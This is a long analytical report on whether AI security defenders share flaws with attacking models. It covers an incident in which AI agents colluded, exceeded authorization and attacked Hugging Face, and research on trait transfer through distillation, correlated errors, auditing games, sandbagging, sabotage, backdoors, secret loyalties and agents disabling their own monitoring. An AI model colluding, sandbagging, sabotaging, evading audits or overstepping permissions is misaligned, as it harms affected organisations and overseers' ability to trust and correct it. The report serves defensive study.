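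The excerpts also count against part of Woodward's account, because some agents were no longer simply doing what they had been asked. The agents had found a way to exchange messages, which OpenAI had not authorized, and some risked failing their own tests to gather information for the others. But Woodward was right that the attack grew out of the assigned task. Nearly all the agents were looking for information about how their tests would be scored, and the investigators found no plan to harm Hugging Face for its own sake.

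Suppose that after the attack a company considers using a sibling of these models, one with the same training lineage, as its defender. On Woodward's reading, the sibling will work hard at whatever task it receives, including defense, so the company should worry mainly about how it words the task. A defender told to reduce the number of open alerts might close them without investigating, and one told to stop an intruder by any means might break into an innocent company whose servers the intruder was using. Careful instructions and good tests of the results would remove much of the danger.

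If Ladish is right, careful instructions are not enough, because the models understood the limits and crossed them. A company that told a sibling model from the same training to stay inside the company's network would also need technical barriers that hold against a model good at getting past them. It should expect the same tendency in other such models, unless the developer has done something to remove it.

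OpenAI reports that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions. This is encouraging for customers, who use the models in a similar form. But the result covers only one kind of misconduct in one kind of test, and a model that behaved well because of its instructions might behave differently under the pressure of a real attack.

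Neither reading implies that a sibling would take the attacker's side. The way the agents treated one another is more relevant to that question. Of the 533 agents using the message board while the attack was growing, more than 90 percent joined it, and Wijk and colleagues describe a general inclination to help peers. One agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent sent it the word "GO" and a six-minute deadline. A defender of the same lineage that read such messages in an attack log might be open to similar persuasion. But a few agents declined to take part, and none had been given the job of protecting Hugging Face, so nobody has shown how these models would have acted in that role.

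The investigators also searched about 1,300 transcripts for agents that tried to warn a human. They found between three and six that considered it, but none that did. One agent reasoned that reporting exposed credentials was not its task. It would be a defender's task, so a defender might well report them. Still, this case offers no evidence that a model will speak up about other AI systems without being told to.

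### GPT-5.6 Sol as an investigator

The inquiry relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model related to the main attacker, even though other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack. The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. They had six days at OpenAI and far more material than they could read, so they used the model to analyze the attack, at a cost of roughly $400,000.

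The three investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any, and they thought that reading the transcripts might have made collusion with the other agents more salient to it. The model often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing, which may have made their account of the agents' deceptions too charitable. They could not tell whether this was an ordinary weakness of a model summarizing a long text or partiality toward other AIs. They checked what they could by hand, but wrote that they had to defer substantially to the model and that an investigation of this kind would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had without AI assistance.

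## Experiments on models that share a training history

The doubt about GPT-5.6 Sol's impartiality is one instance of a broader problem. Anyone choosing an AI defender has to judge how likely it is to share the flaws of an attacker, or of other defenders, whose training was related to its own.

Two models can end up with the same flaw in several ways. Their developers may have started from the same base model, or built different base models from the same web text. One developer may have trained its model on the other model's outputs. Or both developers may have used a method that tends to produce the flaw. Researchers have tested all of these, mostly on small models and often with traits they had planted.

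### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. This method, called distillation, is a cheap way to pass on skills. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that the student can also pick up traits of the teacher that are not in the text, an effect they named subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers instruct a teacher model to love, say, cats and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard any answer containing anything but numbers and separators, and train a student model on 10,000 of the rest, without ever showing it the instruction about cats. Then they ask the student about its favorite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each. Nief and colleagues did this with wolves and a small Qwen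 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A person reading the numbers would have found nothing about wolves in them, but the student mentioned wolves in up to 50 percent of its answers, compared with 9 percent before training.

Worse traits can pass in the same way. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) instructed a teacher model to be evil and trained student models on its filtered, off-topic output. A comparison student gave unsafe answers to 2 percent of the test questions. A student trained on 10,000 of the evil teacher's examples did so for 11 percent, and one trained on 40,000 did so for 34 percent. When asked what it would wish for, the student trained on 40,000 examples answered that it would eliminate the laws restricting it. A developer who first trains a model on a small part of a dataset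 could therefore see almost nothing wrong and still get a misaligned model from the full dataset.

The effect is unreliable, though. Nief and colleagues call it an artifact of LoRA, a common shortcut in which developers train a small add-on to the network and leave the rest unchanged. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained the whole network and mostly disappeared when they changed the standing instructions between training and testing. After the change in instructions, the student that had mentioned wolves in half its answers did so in only 13 to 20 percent. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree about LoRA because they produced the effect by training a whole network, though a very small one. Africa and Mani (2026) wanted to include subliminal learning in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* but could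 not produce it reliably. A developer who trains on a misaligned model's output may well avoid passing on the misalignment, but would be unwise to assume so.

### Why the starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also gave a mathematical reason to expect the effect when teacher and student start out as the same model. In a simplified version, planting the trait moves the teacher's parameters a small step, d, away from the shared starting point. The teacher's outputs on any set of inputs then change by roughly Jd, where the matrix J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. If the student, still at the starting point, is trained to minimize the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, its first step is proportional to JᵀJd. The dot product of JᵀJd with the teacher's step d is |Jd|², which can't be negative. The student's first step therefore never points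 away from the teacher, and it points toward the teacher whenever the trait has changed the outputs at all, even if the outputs are only numbers.

The proof holds only if J is the same for both models. A student that starts from different parameters has a different J, and its step could point in any direction. The proof also covers only a single small step, while real training takes thousands.

Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied what happens over many training steps in a small network that reads handwritten digits. The network had one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs that meant nothing. The teacher learned to read digits. A student with the same starting parameters then learned to copy only the teacher's spare outputs, on images of random noise. Afterwards the student could read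 55 percent of real digits, compared with 10 percent for guessing. About 78 percent of its training steps had pointed very slightly toward better digit reading. When Kitkana and Arora removed that slight component from each step, the student copied the spare outputs just as well, but its digit reading fell to 10 percent.

A shared starting point greatly helps preferences pass between language models, but it isn't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues used lists of numbers to pass animal preferences between small models, varying how much the models had in common. They counted a run as a clear success only if the student model favored the animal more than every comparison student did. The comparison students had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers.

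| What teacher and student had in common | Clear successes | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% of runs | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the training data, but not starting parameters | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Not even the architecture | 14% | 2.5 points |

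*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) likewise reports much weaker transfer between different models than within one. This suggests that a defender from a different base model is fairly safe from traits passed through numbers. Tang and colleagues also tried a richer form of distillation, in which the student learns the probability the teacher gives every possible next word. Students that shared the teacher's base model then had no consistent advantage in picking up the trait, and a preference for bears passed in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. A developer can compute those probabilities for any open-weight model, so a flawed open-weight model could pass its flaw to students with different ancestry.

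### Leanings that pass through correct answers

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, used training data closer to ordinary practice than lists of random numbers, which no security company trains its product on. They made two versions of a Qwen model, one more willing to risk harming people for a business goal and one less willing. Both versions answered the same reasoning and knowledge questions, which had nothing to do with safety. Tang and Yen then used only the correct answers to train three smaller models, two of them from other companies.

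The students became better at the questions, and they also took on their teacher's leaning. In scenarios where a manager has to choose between an operational goal and people's safety, IBM's Granite model avoided the harm 52 percent of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 28 percent after learning from the harm-accepting teacher. The two teachers would have chosen different words at only about 2 percent of positions in the text, often bland words like "rather" and "hold". Leaving those positions out of the training removed 59 percent of the gap for Granite but only 29 percent for the Qwen student. Tang and Yen then gave the students two kinds of safety training. Fine-tuning on safety examples made them less cautious. Training them to prefer better answers to worse ones made them more cautious, but a student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than a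 student of the unmodified model.

The effect was weaker when Tang and Yen used teachers built on a model from the French company Mistral, and Granite hardly responded. The students also did not consistently become more or less willing to carry out harmful requests. A student seems to inherit some of its teacher's leanings, but a defender's owner would find it hard to predict which ones.

Keeping the teacher's text out of the training doesn't protect the student either. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) had students write their own answers while a misaligned teacher from the same model only scored the words. The students still became misaligned, more so than students that had learned from the teacher's text. Askin and colleagues also found that this sort of misalignment was easy to undo, either by training on good answers to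 almost any one kind of question or by training under an aligned teacher. A security company that trains an inherited model further may therefore remove an inherited flaw without knowing it was there, but it can't confirm the removal if the flaw never showed in its tests.

### Common web text and common methods

Developers that never use one another's models still train on much of the same public text, including novels about murderous computers and technical papers about deceptive AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and varied only the material about AI. Then they gave each model scenarios with two options. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can make it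 loyal either to the developers' goals or to the current model's own goals.

A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned option 45 percent of the time. Removing most of the discussion of AI lowered this to 31 percent, and adding invented documents about misaligned AI raised it to 51 percent. Adding documents in which AI systems behaved well lowered it to 9 percent, by far the largest change, though they made up only about 1 percent of the training text. On questions about situations the invented documents did not cover, the examples of good behavior still lowered the rate from 40 percent to 6 percent, while the examples of misaligned AI made no difference.

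The models then went through the usual further training in helpfulness and safety. With a standing instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose badly 34 percent of the time, and the model trained on good examples did so 9 percent of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier for later training to target.

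Answering a question with two options is very different from defending a network, and these models are small by current standards. Still, the experiment gives a reason to doubt that buying defenders from different companies removes every common cause of misalignment, because the companies may all have started with text that pushes models the same way. It also suggests a fairly cheap remedy. If only some companies adopt it, their models will differ from the others'.

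Rival companies also share training methods. Africa and Mani, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, studied consistency training, which teaches a model to agree with itself across different attempts or wordings. They note that related techniques went into the Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen models. They applied seven versions to 108 models that they had deliberately made misaligned. The training usually reduced cheating on tasks and general malice, but it usually increased sycophancy, which they measured by whether a model confirmed a user's wrong arithmetic. Part of the reason is that a method that generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score will make a flaw more common if high-scoring answers tend to have it, and agreeable answers may well score highly. Two companies with no contact could therefore both produce defenders that are too quick to agree when a technician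 says an alarm is false.

### The same mistakes at different companies

The experiments above planted a trait and followed it. Another approach is to test whether the models that companies have released make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they picked at random. On another set, they did so 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent at random.

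Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did models with the same architecture, but these effects were modest, at most about 8 percentage points. The more accurate two models were, the more their remaining mistakes coincided, even if the models came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend among 130 models, after correcting for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. This trend makes it harder for an owner to find several excellent defenders with different weaknesses, though both studies used multiple-choice tests and models that are now old.

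Goel and colleagues also had models grade one another's answers without an answer key. The graders favored models that made mistakes like their own. One large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51 percent to 41. If a company has one AI defender review the work of a similar one, the review is likely to be too lenient.

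Models can share errors without sharing goals. Two models that both give Sydney as the capital of Australia will each mark the other's answer correct, and this requires no loyalty between them. A common goal would not necessarily make two models allies either. If each model's main goal were to keep itself running, the two might compete for the same servers. Whether AI systems with different goals would make deals is a separate question. Some of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did help one another, but they also had similar tasks and a way to communicate. None of these findings establishes that a defender would side with an attacker because the two are related.

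A shared error can be harmful even if none of the defenders is disloyal. If three defenders all mistake a certain kind of intrusion for routine maintenance, an attacker who discovers this can get past all three.

### Knight and Leveson's twenty-seven programs

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. Some had proposed having several teams write the same program separately, running all the versions together, and using the majority output. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its flaps and slats. The scheme's reliability depended on the assumption that programs written independently would also fail independently, which nobody had properly tested.

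*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were forbidden to discuss the work with each other, and every program had to pass 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

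Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. If program i fails with probability pᵢ and the failures are independent, the chance that none fails on a given input is the product of all the terms (1 − pᵢ). Adding the chance that exactly one fails and subtracting the total from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the expected number of joint failures at 127 in the million inputs. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

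The students had made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem. One task was to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another only 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. But whenever the second program failed, so did the first. The shared mistakes appeared at both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them.

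In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They had 23 models from several companies each write the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 programs passed the trial cases. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 115 joint failures in a million inputs, but there were 429. Many of these came from hard or ambiguous parts of the instructions, which all the models shared. Three AI defenders working from one badly written security policy would have the same problem.

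Redundancy still helped, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131 times on average, and about two-thirds of all possible trios never failed. If failures had been independent, the average trio would have failed less than once. Knight and Leveson had reached much the same conclusion. They did not reject the method, but they advised against relying on it where lives were at stake until there was more evidence.

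More testing won't necessarily supply that evidence. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when failures have to be extremely rare. AI defenders are also difficult to test because only a major attack would trigger the joint failure that an owner most fears, and random test inputs are unlikely to include anything the defenders would take for one.

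### What a second supplier buys

Suppose a hospital has three AI defenders, each of which misses 10 percent of serious intrusions. If they fail independently, all three miss the same intrusion in 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of cases. Now suppose a shared flaw makes all three fail together in 5 percent of cases, while each one's overall miss rate stays at 10 percent. In the other 95 percent of cases, each fails independently at a rate q, where 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q is about 5.3 percent. The chance that all three fail is then 0.05 + 0.95q³, or just over 5 percent, which is about one intrusion in 20 instead of one in 1,000. No single defender's record would show the hospital this difference. Buying seven more defenders with the same flaw would leave the figure at about 5 percent.

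Buying from different suppliers makes joint failures less likely to the extent that it makes the defenders' common flaw rarer. If it cut that flaw from 5 percent of cases to 1 percent, all three defenders would fail together in about 1.1 percent of cases. That is still ten times the rate for defenders that fail independently, but nearly five times lower than before. A second supplier also protects the hospital if the first one's model refuses to help, as the hosted models did at Hugging Face, or if the first one ships a faulty update.

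Diversity adds a risk when the defenders can act on their own, because one disloyal defender is enough to let an intruder in. If each supplier's model has an independent 10 percent chance of being disloyal, the chance that at least one of three is disloyal is 27 percent, compared with 10 percent for three copies of a single model. The hospital can avoid this added risk and keep most of the benefit by letting any one defender raise an alarm but requiring all three to agree before they disconnect anything important. A single disloyal defender could then block a disconnection the hospital needs, so the technician on duty should be able to overrule it.

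Distillation reduces the benefit of using models from different companies. If one company trains its model on another's outputs, a customer who buys from both may get two models with much the same leanings, as the results for the Granite students of the Qwen teachers suggest. The customer may have no way of knowing that the models are related. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

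An owner can ask suppliers which base models and teachers they used, and can also measure overlap directly by testing candidates on records of past intrusions and counting those that two candidates both miss. The best partner for a defender may not be the most accurate one available. Suppose the first defender misses 10 percent of intrusions. If a second also misses 10 percent, and a shared flaw makes both miss the same 5 percent, then about 5.3 percent will go unnoticed by either, assuming their other misses are independent. A weaker partner that misses 15 percent independently would reduce that to 1.5 percent. Counting joint misses can reveal shared mistakes but not necessarily a shared hidden aim, because two defenders with the same aim could both catch every past intrusion. Finding such an aim would require examining the models themselves.

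## Auditing games that search a model for hidden aims

An alignment audit looks for a model's hidden aims by testing its behavior or by inspecting its internals and training data. It is the most direct check an owner could make before relying on an AI defender, but an ordinary audit does not show how well auditing works. If auditors examine a commercial model and find nothing, the model may have no hidden aims, or the auditors may have missed them.

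Researchers get around this problem with auditing games, in which one group trains a hidden aim into a model and other people, who don't know what the aim is, try to find it. The idea of planting bad behavior to study it is older. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) reported that planted deception could persist through safety training, so developers could not count on removing a hidden aim they had failed to find.

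### Anthropic's game with four teams

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic had four teams of people investigate a model with a hidden aim. Developers often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second AI system that scores the chatbot's answers in place of a human judge. Reward models have biases, and a chatbot can earn high scores by exploiting them instead of helping the user. Marks and colleagues trained their model to seek high scores this way and to conceal that aim.

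Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the training, with some changes, on an open-weight model and describe it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The model first read synthetic documents about 52 biases of reward models, such as favoring answers that recommend films, urge people to vote or give numbers with needless decimal places. It then practiced exploiting most of these biases, but the researchers held five back. The replica exploited those five too, as a model would if it had adopted the general aim of exploiting reward models' biases rather than only a set of habits. The documents also described a bias against answers admitting that training might have gone wrong, so keeping the aim secret also served it. Finally, the researchers trained the model to withstand interrogation.

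*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden aim. When Marks and colleagues had the original model complete a passage about an AI assistant's strange behavior, it mentioned the biases in 11.4 percent of samples. The replica had the same aim but almost never mentioned them, so an auditor who took a hundred samples from it would probably have seen no mention at all.

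Looking inside the replica was more productive. Its makers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. One feature was active when the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or telling someone to vote, and also when it read the documents about biases. But the same feature responded to chemistry terms, and the researchers already knew what they were looking for. They were unsure whether finding the feature would have helped a team that didn't know.

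Anthropic later gave the original game to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent won 13 percent of the time, and often failed because it stuck with an early guess. Running many agents at once and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42 percent. A search engine for the model's training data and tools for reading its internal activity were key to winning. Anthropic had developed the agents on this game, which may have inflated both figures.

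### Fifty-six models with planted behaviors

Auditing one model can't show how well audits work in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors in Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, using four training recipes for each behavior to produce 56 models. Some behaviors were mostly silly, such as growing peppier as a conversation goes on. Others would alarm a government, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team also trained all 56 models not to confess to their planted behaviors.

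The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of every run. A run succeeded if any of the guesses was correct. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with only a chat window, and in 58 percent with its best tool, which had a helper model write many varied short texts for the audited model to continue.

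Some behaviors were much easier to find than others. Using chat alone, the agent recognized a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. How the models were trained also made a large difference. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it. It succeeded 22.2 percent of the time on the hardest group, which had learned from examples and had more effective training against confessing. For that group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than about two percentage points, and most made the agent do worse.

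One of the planted behaviors resembles defection because it appears only in certain circumstances. The model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely noticed this through chat. But when the agent had the model write the users' side of conversations, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Someone auditing a defender that would defect only in a major attack would need a similar clue about which situations to test.

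The agent knew that every model had something to find, and it had ten guesses, so 58 percent shouldn't be read as the detection rate of a real audit. Because every model had something to find, the benchmark also couldn't measure false alarms. But the agent often used its tools badly. It never tried plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it, so a better auditor would probably find more.

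### A game about withheld ability

A defender can withhold its help by pretending to be less capable than it is, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in which a red team prepared five models. Two of them deliberately underperformed on some tests and three were honest. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to work out which models were sandbagging.

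The blue team caught one sandbagger, missed the other and accused all three honest models, mostly because those models had harmless quirks that looked suspicious. In the next phase, the team had 80 more hours and permission to train the models. It found the sandbagger it had missed but still classified only two of the five models correctly, slightly worse than the average result of random guessing. A game with one blue team and so few models can't establish a reliable detection rate, but it shows that competent people can fail badly at this task and that honest models can be as hard to classify as sandbaggers.

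Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. After training on a single correctly answered test question, the sandbaggers performed at their full ability. Some honest models also improved, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging, but an owner who only wants a working defender may not need to know. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers routinely train models this way.

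A hospital could train its defender on past intrusions in the same way, if the supplier allowed it. But the training worked only when the examples came from the task the model was underperforming on. If a defender held back only during major attacks, the hospital would have to train it on major attacks, and the hospital may never have had one. Taylor and colleagues also caution that their sandbaggers, which had simply learned to underperform under certain conditions, may have been easier to correct than a model that withholds effort for its own reasons.

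### Audits of models before release

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a lighter version of the audit that Anthropic runs on its new models in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign ones. An AI agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and Sam Bowman, a researcher at the company, had two hours to judge the results. He classified all five models correctly and put the chance of sabotage above 97 percent for the saboteurs.

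These saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their aims, and one of them wrote in its reasoning that its "actual hidden goal" was to sabotage Anthropic. Even so, the agent's summary exposed only one of the three. The agent had flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but the average scores obscured these, and Bowman found them by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

Outside auditors have also looked for sabotage in released models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) found no confirmed case among four leading models, although two Claude models often refused to help with safety research. The institute's expanded test, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* (2026), used four newer Claude models as research agents in 297 simulated scenarios, and none started any sabotage. If each scenario counts as one independent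 trial, zero cases in 297 is still compatible with a true rate of about 1 percent.

The same evaluation tested what a model does when it takes over work in which sabotage is already under way. Claude Mythos Preview, the model used in Project Glasswing, continued the sabotage 7 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for Sonnet 4.6, 3 percent for Opus 4.6 and never for Opus 4.7. When the earlier history included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, what it told the user conflicted with its private reasoning 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 to 8 percent for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. This test matters for networks in which several agents share work, as they would in Britain's Cyber Shield, because one defender may inherit a task that another has corrupted.

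Some audits do find bad behavior. In September 2026 UK AISI reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked other organizations' software supply chains without permission more often than the company's earlier models did. Developers also report bad behavior by their own models in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that the model's internal activity indicated it was aware of crossing a line. Misconduct is also discovered after release. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

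### Planted aims and aims that arise in training

Every detection rate in these games comes from models whose flaws researchers planted. Owners also worry about aims that arose by accident during training, which may be harder to find. Researchers usually plant a behavior with brief extra training on one narrow subject. Sheshadri and colleagues point to evidence that such training changes a small part of the network in ways people can interpret. An aim that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such concentrated trace.

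A model whose hidden aims arose naturally could also be easier to catch than one trained to sandbag. A model that has directly learned to sandbag need not reason about it, whereas one that decides to sandbag in pursuit of a goal may write down its reasoning, where an auditor can read it. Taylor and colleagues raise this possibility, but add that such a model might also adapt to resist the auditors. Settling the question would require a collection of models with known, naturally arising hidden aims, which nobody has.

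### Models that recognize tests

Most audits test behavior, so they depend on the model behaving as it would in real use. All the models in UK AISI's sabotage evaluation could reliably tell its scenarios from real use when asked to. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that Mythos 5 was sometimes aware of being tested without saying so.

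It does no harm for a model to recognize a test if it still behaves as it otherwise would. cheema calls this consistency evaluation invariance and notes that Anthropic asks for it in Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on how much less a model cheats when it is told of a test. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated on a programming task in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence had hardly any effect on its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57 percent to 53. An auditor whose tests were that obvious would have understated Fable 5.2's cheating nearly fivefold. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.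 It also showed a risk in taking a model's word for what it did. Peralice at first thought that the grading software had flagged honest solutions by mistake, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own code.

Auditors can make their tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an AI auditor real codebases, tool definitions and standing instructions. The auditor's score on a measure of how well its test conversations passed for real ones rose from 4.6 percent to 32.8 percent. The audited models did not cheat significantly more or less in the more realistic tests, which suggests that the less realistic ones had not missed much cheating. But no auditor can stage a real national emergency. UK AISI also acknowledges that a sophisticated model might attempt sabotage only when confident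 of success, and that the institute's method might not catch this.

### What a customer can inspect

A developer can read its model's internal activity, search the training data and train the model further to see what changes. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can do much of this but rarely has the training data. A company that rents a hosted model may have little more than a chat window. With that level of access, the AuditBench agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs.

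The benefit of the extra access is less clear than Anthropic's game suggests. In AuditBench, the tools for reading internal activity did worse than the best tools for testing behavior, and one meant to push the audited model toward honesty lowered the agent's success rate to 22.3 percent. Models pushed this way often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent followed false leads. In the sandbagging game, measurements of internal activity gave better evidence than reading transcripts, but they also produced false alarms, and the blue team found the measurements hard to trust. Access to a model's internals seems most useful to skilled investigators who already have a good idea of what to look for. AuditBench did not test searching the training data, so its results are no reason to doubt the value of such searches.

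A hospital buying a defender will therefore depend on its supplier's audit, or on an outside auditor with access from the supplier. Besides the verdict, the hospital can reasonably ask how many planted aims the auditors found in tests, how many sound models they wrongly flagged, and whether a person read the worst transcripts.

### Secret loyalties

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, June 2026) uses the term secret loyalty for an aim that a person or group deliberately plants in a model so that it works for their interests while appearing to serve its users. A backdoor makes a model misbehave when it encounters a particular trigger, whereas a model with a secret loyalty looks for opportunities by itself. Banerjee and Aarne consider backdoors feasible already. They think current models lack the intelligence and situational awareness to scheme on someone's behalf, but that models may acquire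 both soon.

They consider states the most likely culprits, since states have the money, the skill and a history of sabotaging important technology. An employee with access to training could also do it, as a foreign recruit or out of a private grievance. Executives deserve particular scrutiny because they can often override security controls and explain away unusual access. A misaligned model could also pass on its own aims while helping to train its successor. Developers have given models many opportunities to do this. Anthropic, for example, uses Claude to generate training data, write research code and assess the alignment of new models, according to Treutlein and colleagues. If an older model had a hidden aim, its successor's auditor might share it.

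AI defenders would be attractive targets because one subverted model could serve thousands of customers. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence corrupting a popular coding agent, which then adds flaws to American software for nine months before anyone notices. The software's owners have to treat everything the agent wrote in that time as suspect. The owner of a subverted defender would likewise have years of reports that all was well and no way to know which were true.

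Banerjee and Aarne think behavioral tests alone are unlikely to find either backdoors or secret loyalties, and they recommend combining inspection of a model's internals with audits of its training data. Auditing the data is difficult because there is so much of it. They cite research in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of several sizes. By their figures, those documents would make up about three of every billion tokens in a very large model's training data, so auditors who read a random sample would almost certainly miss them.

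They also recommend recording where training data came from and requiring several people to approve changes to it. Customers could use another of their proposals, comparing a digital fingerprint of the running model with that of the audited model. This would reveal a later substitution, but not a loyalty the model already had when it was audited. They also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check one another.

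### What a passed audit is worth

Suppose a defender has a 10 percent chance of having a hidden aim that its owner would reject, and an audit catches 75 percent of such defenders and wrongly flags 5 percent of sound ones. Among 1,000 defenders, 100 have hidden aims, and the audit catches 75 and passes 25. Of the 900 sound defenders, it wrongly flags 45 and passes 855. A total of 880 defenders pass, and 25 of them, about 2.8 percent, have hidden aims.

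In general, if p is the chance of a hidden aim before the audit, d the share of misaligned defenders that the audit catches and f the share of sound ones that it wrongly flags, the chance that remains after a pass is

p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

The audit has cut the risk by almost three-quarters. In the earlier example, where a disloyal defender made a successful attack ten times as damaging, the defender was worth having only if the chance of disloyalty was below about 3 percent. A pass on this audit would put the chance just below that limit. If the audit caught only 22.2 percent of misaligned defenders, the average for AuditBench's hardest models, a pass would leave a chance of about 8.3 percent, and the owner would be better off without the defender.

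A failed audit does not prove disloyalty either. Of the 120 defenders that the audit flagged, 45 were sound. False accusations also do harm, as spy hunters have found with people. If only 1 percent of defenders had hidden aims, about 87 percent of the flagged ones would be sound.

Repeating the audit reduces the remaining risk only if the second audit catches misaligned defenders that the first one missed. If the second audit's misses were independent of the first's, it would catch about three-quarters of the 25 misaligned defenders that had passed, and the chance of a hidden aim after two passes would fall to about 0.8 percent. But if those 25 passed because they recognized the tests, or because their aims would show only in a real crisis, a second audit of the same kind would pass all of them again. It would also wrongly flag a few more of the sound defenders, so the misaligned share of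 those that passed twice would rise slightly, to about 3 percent.

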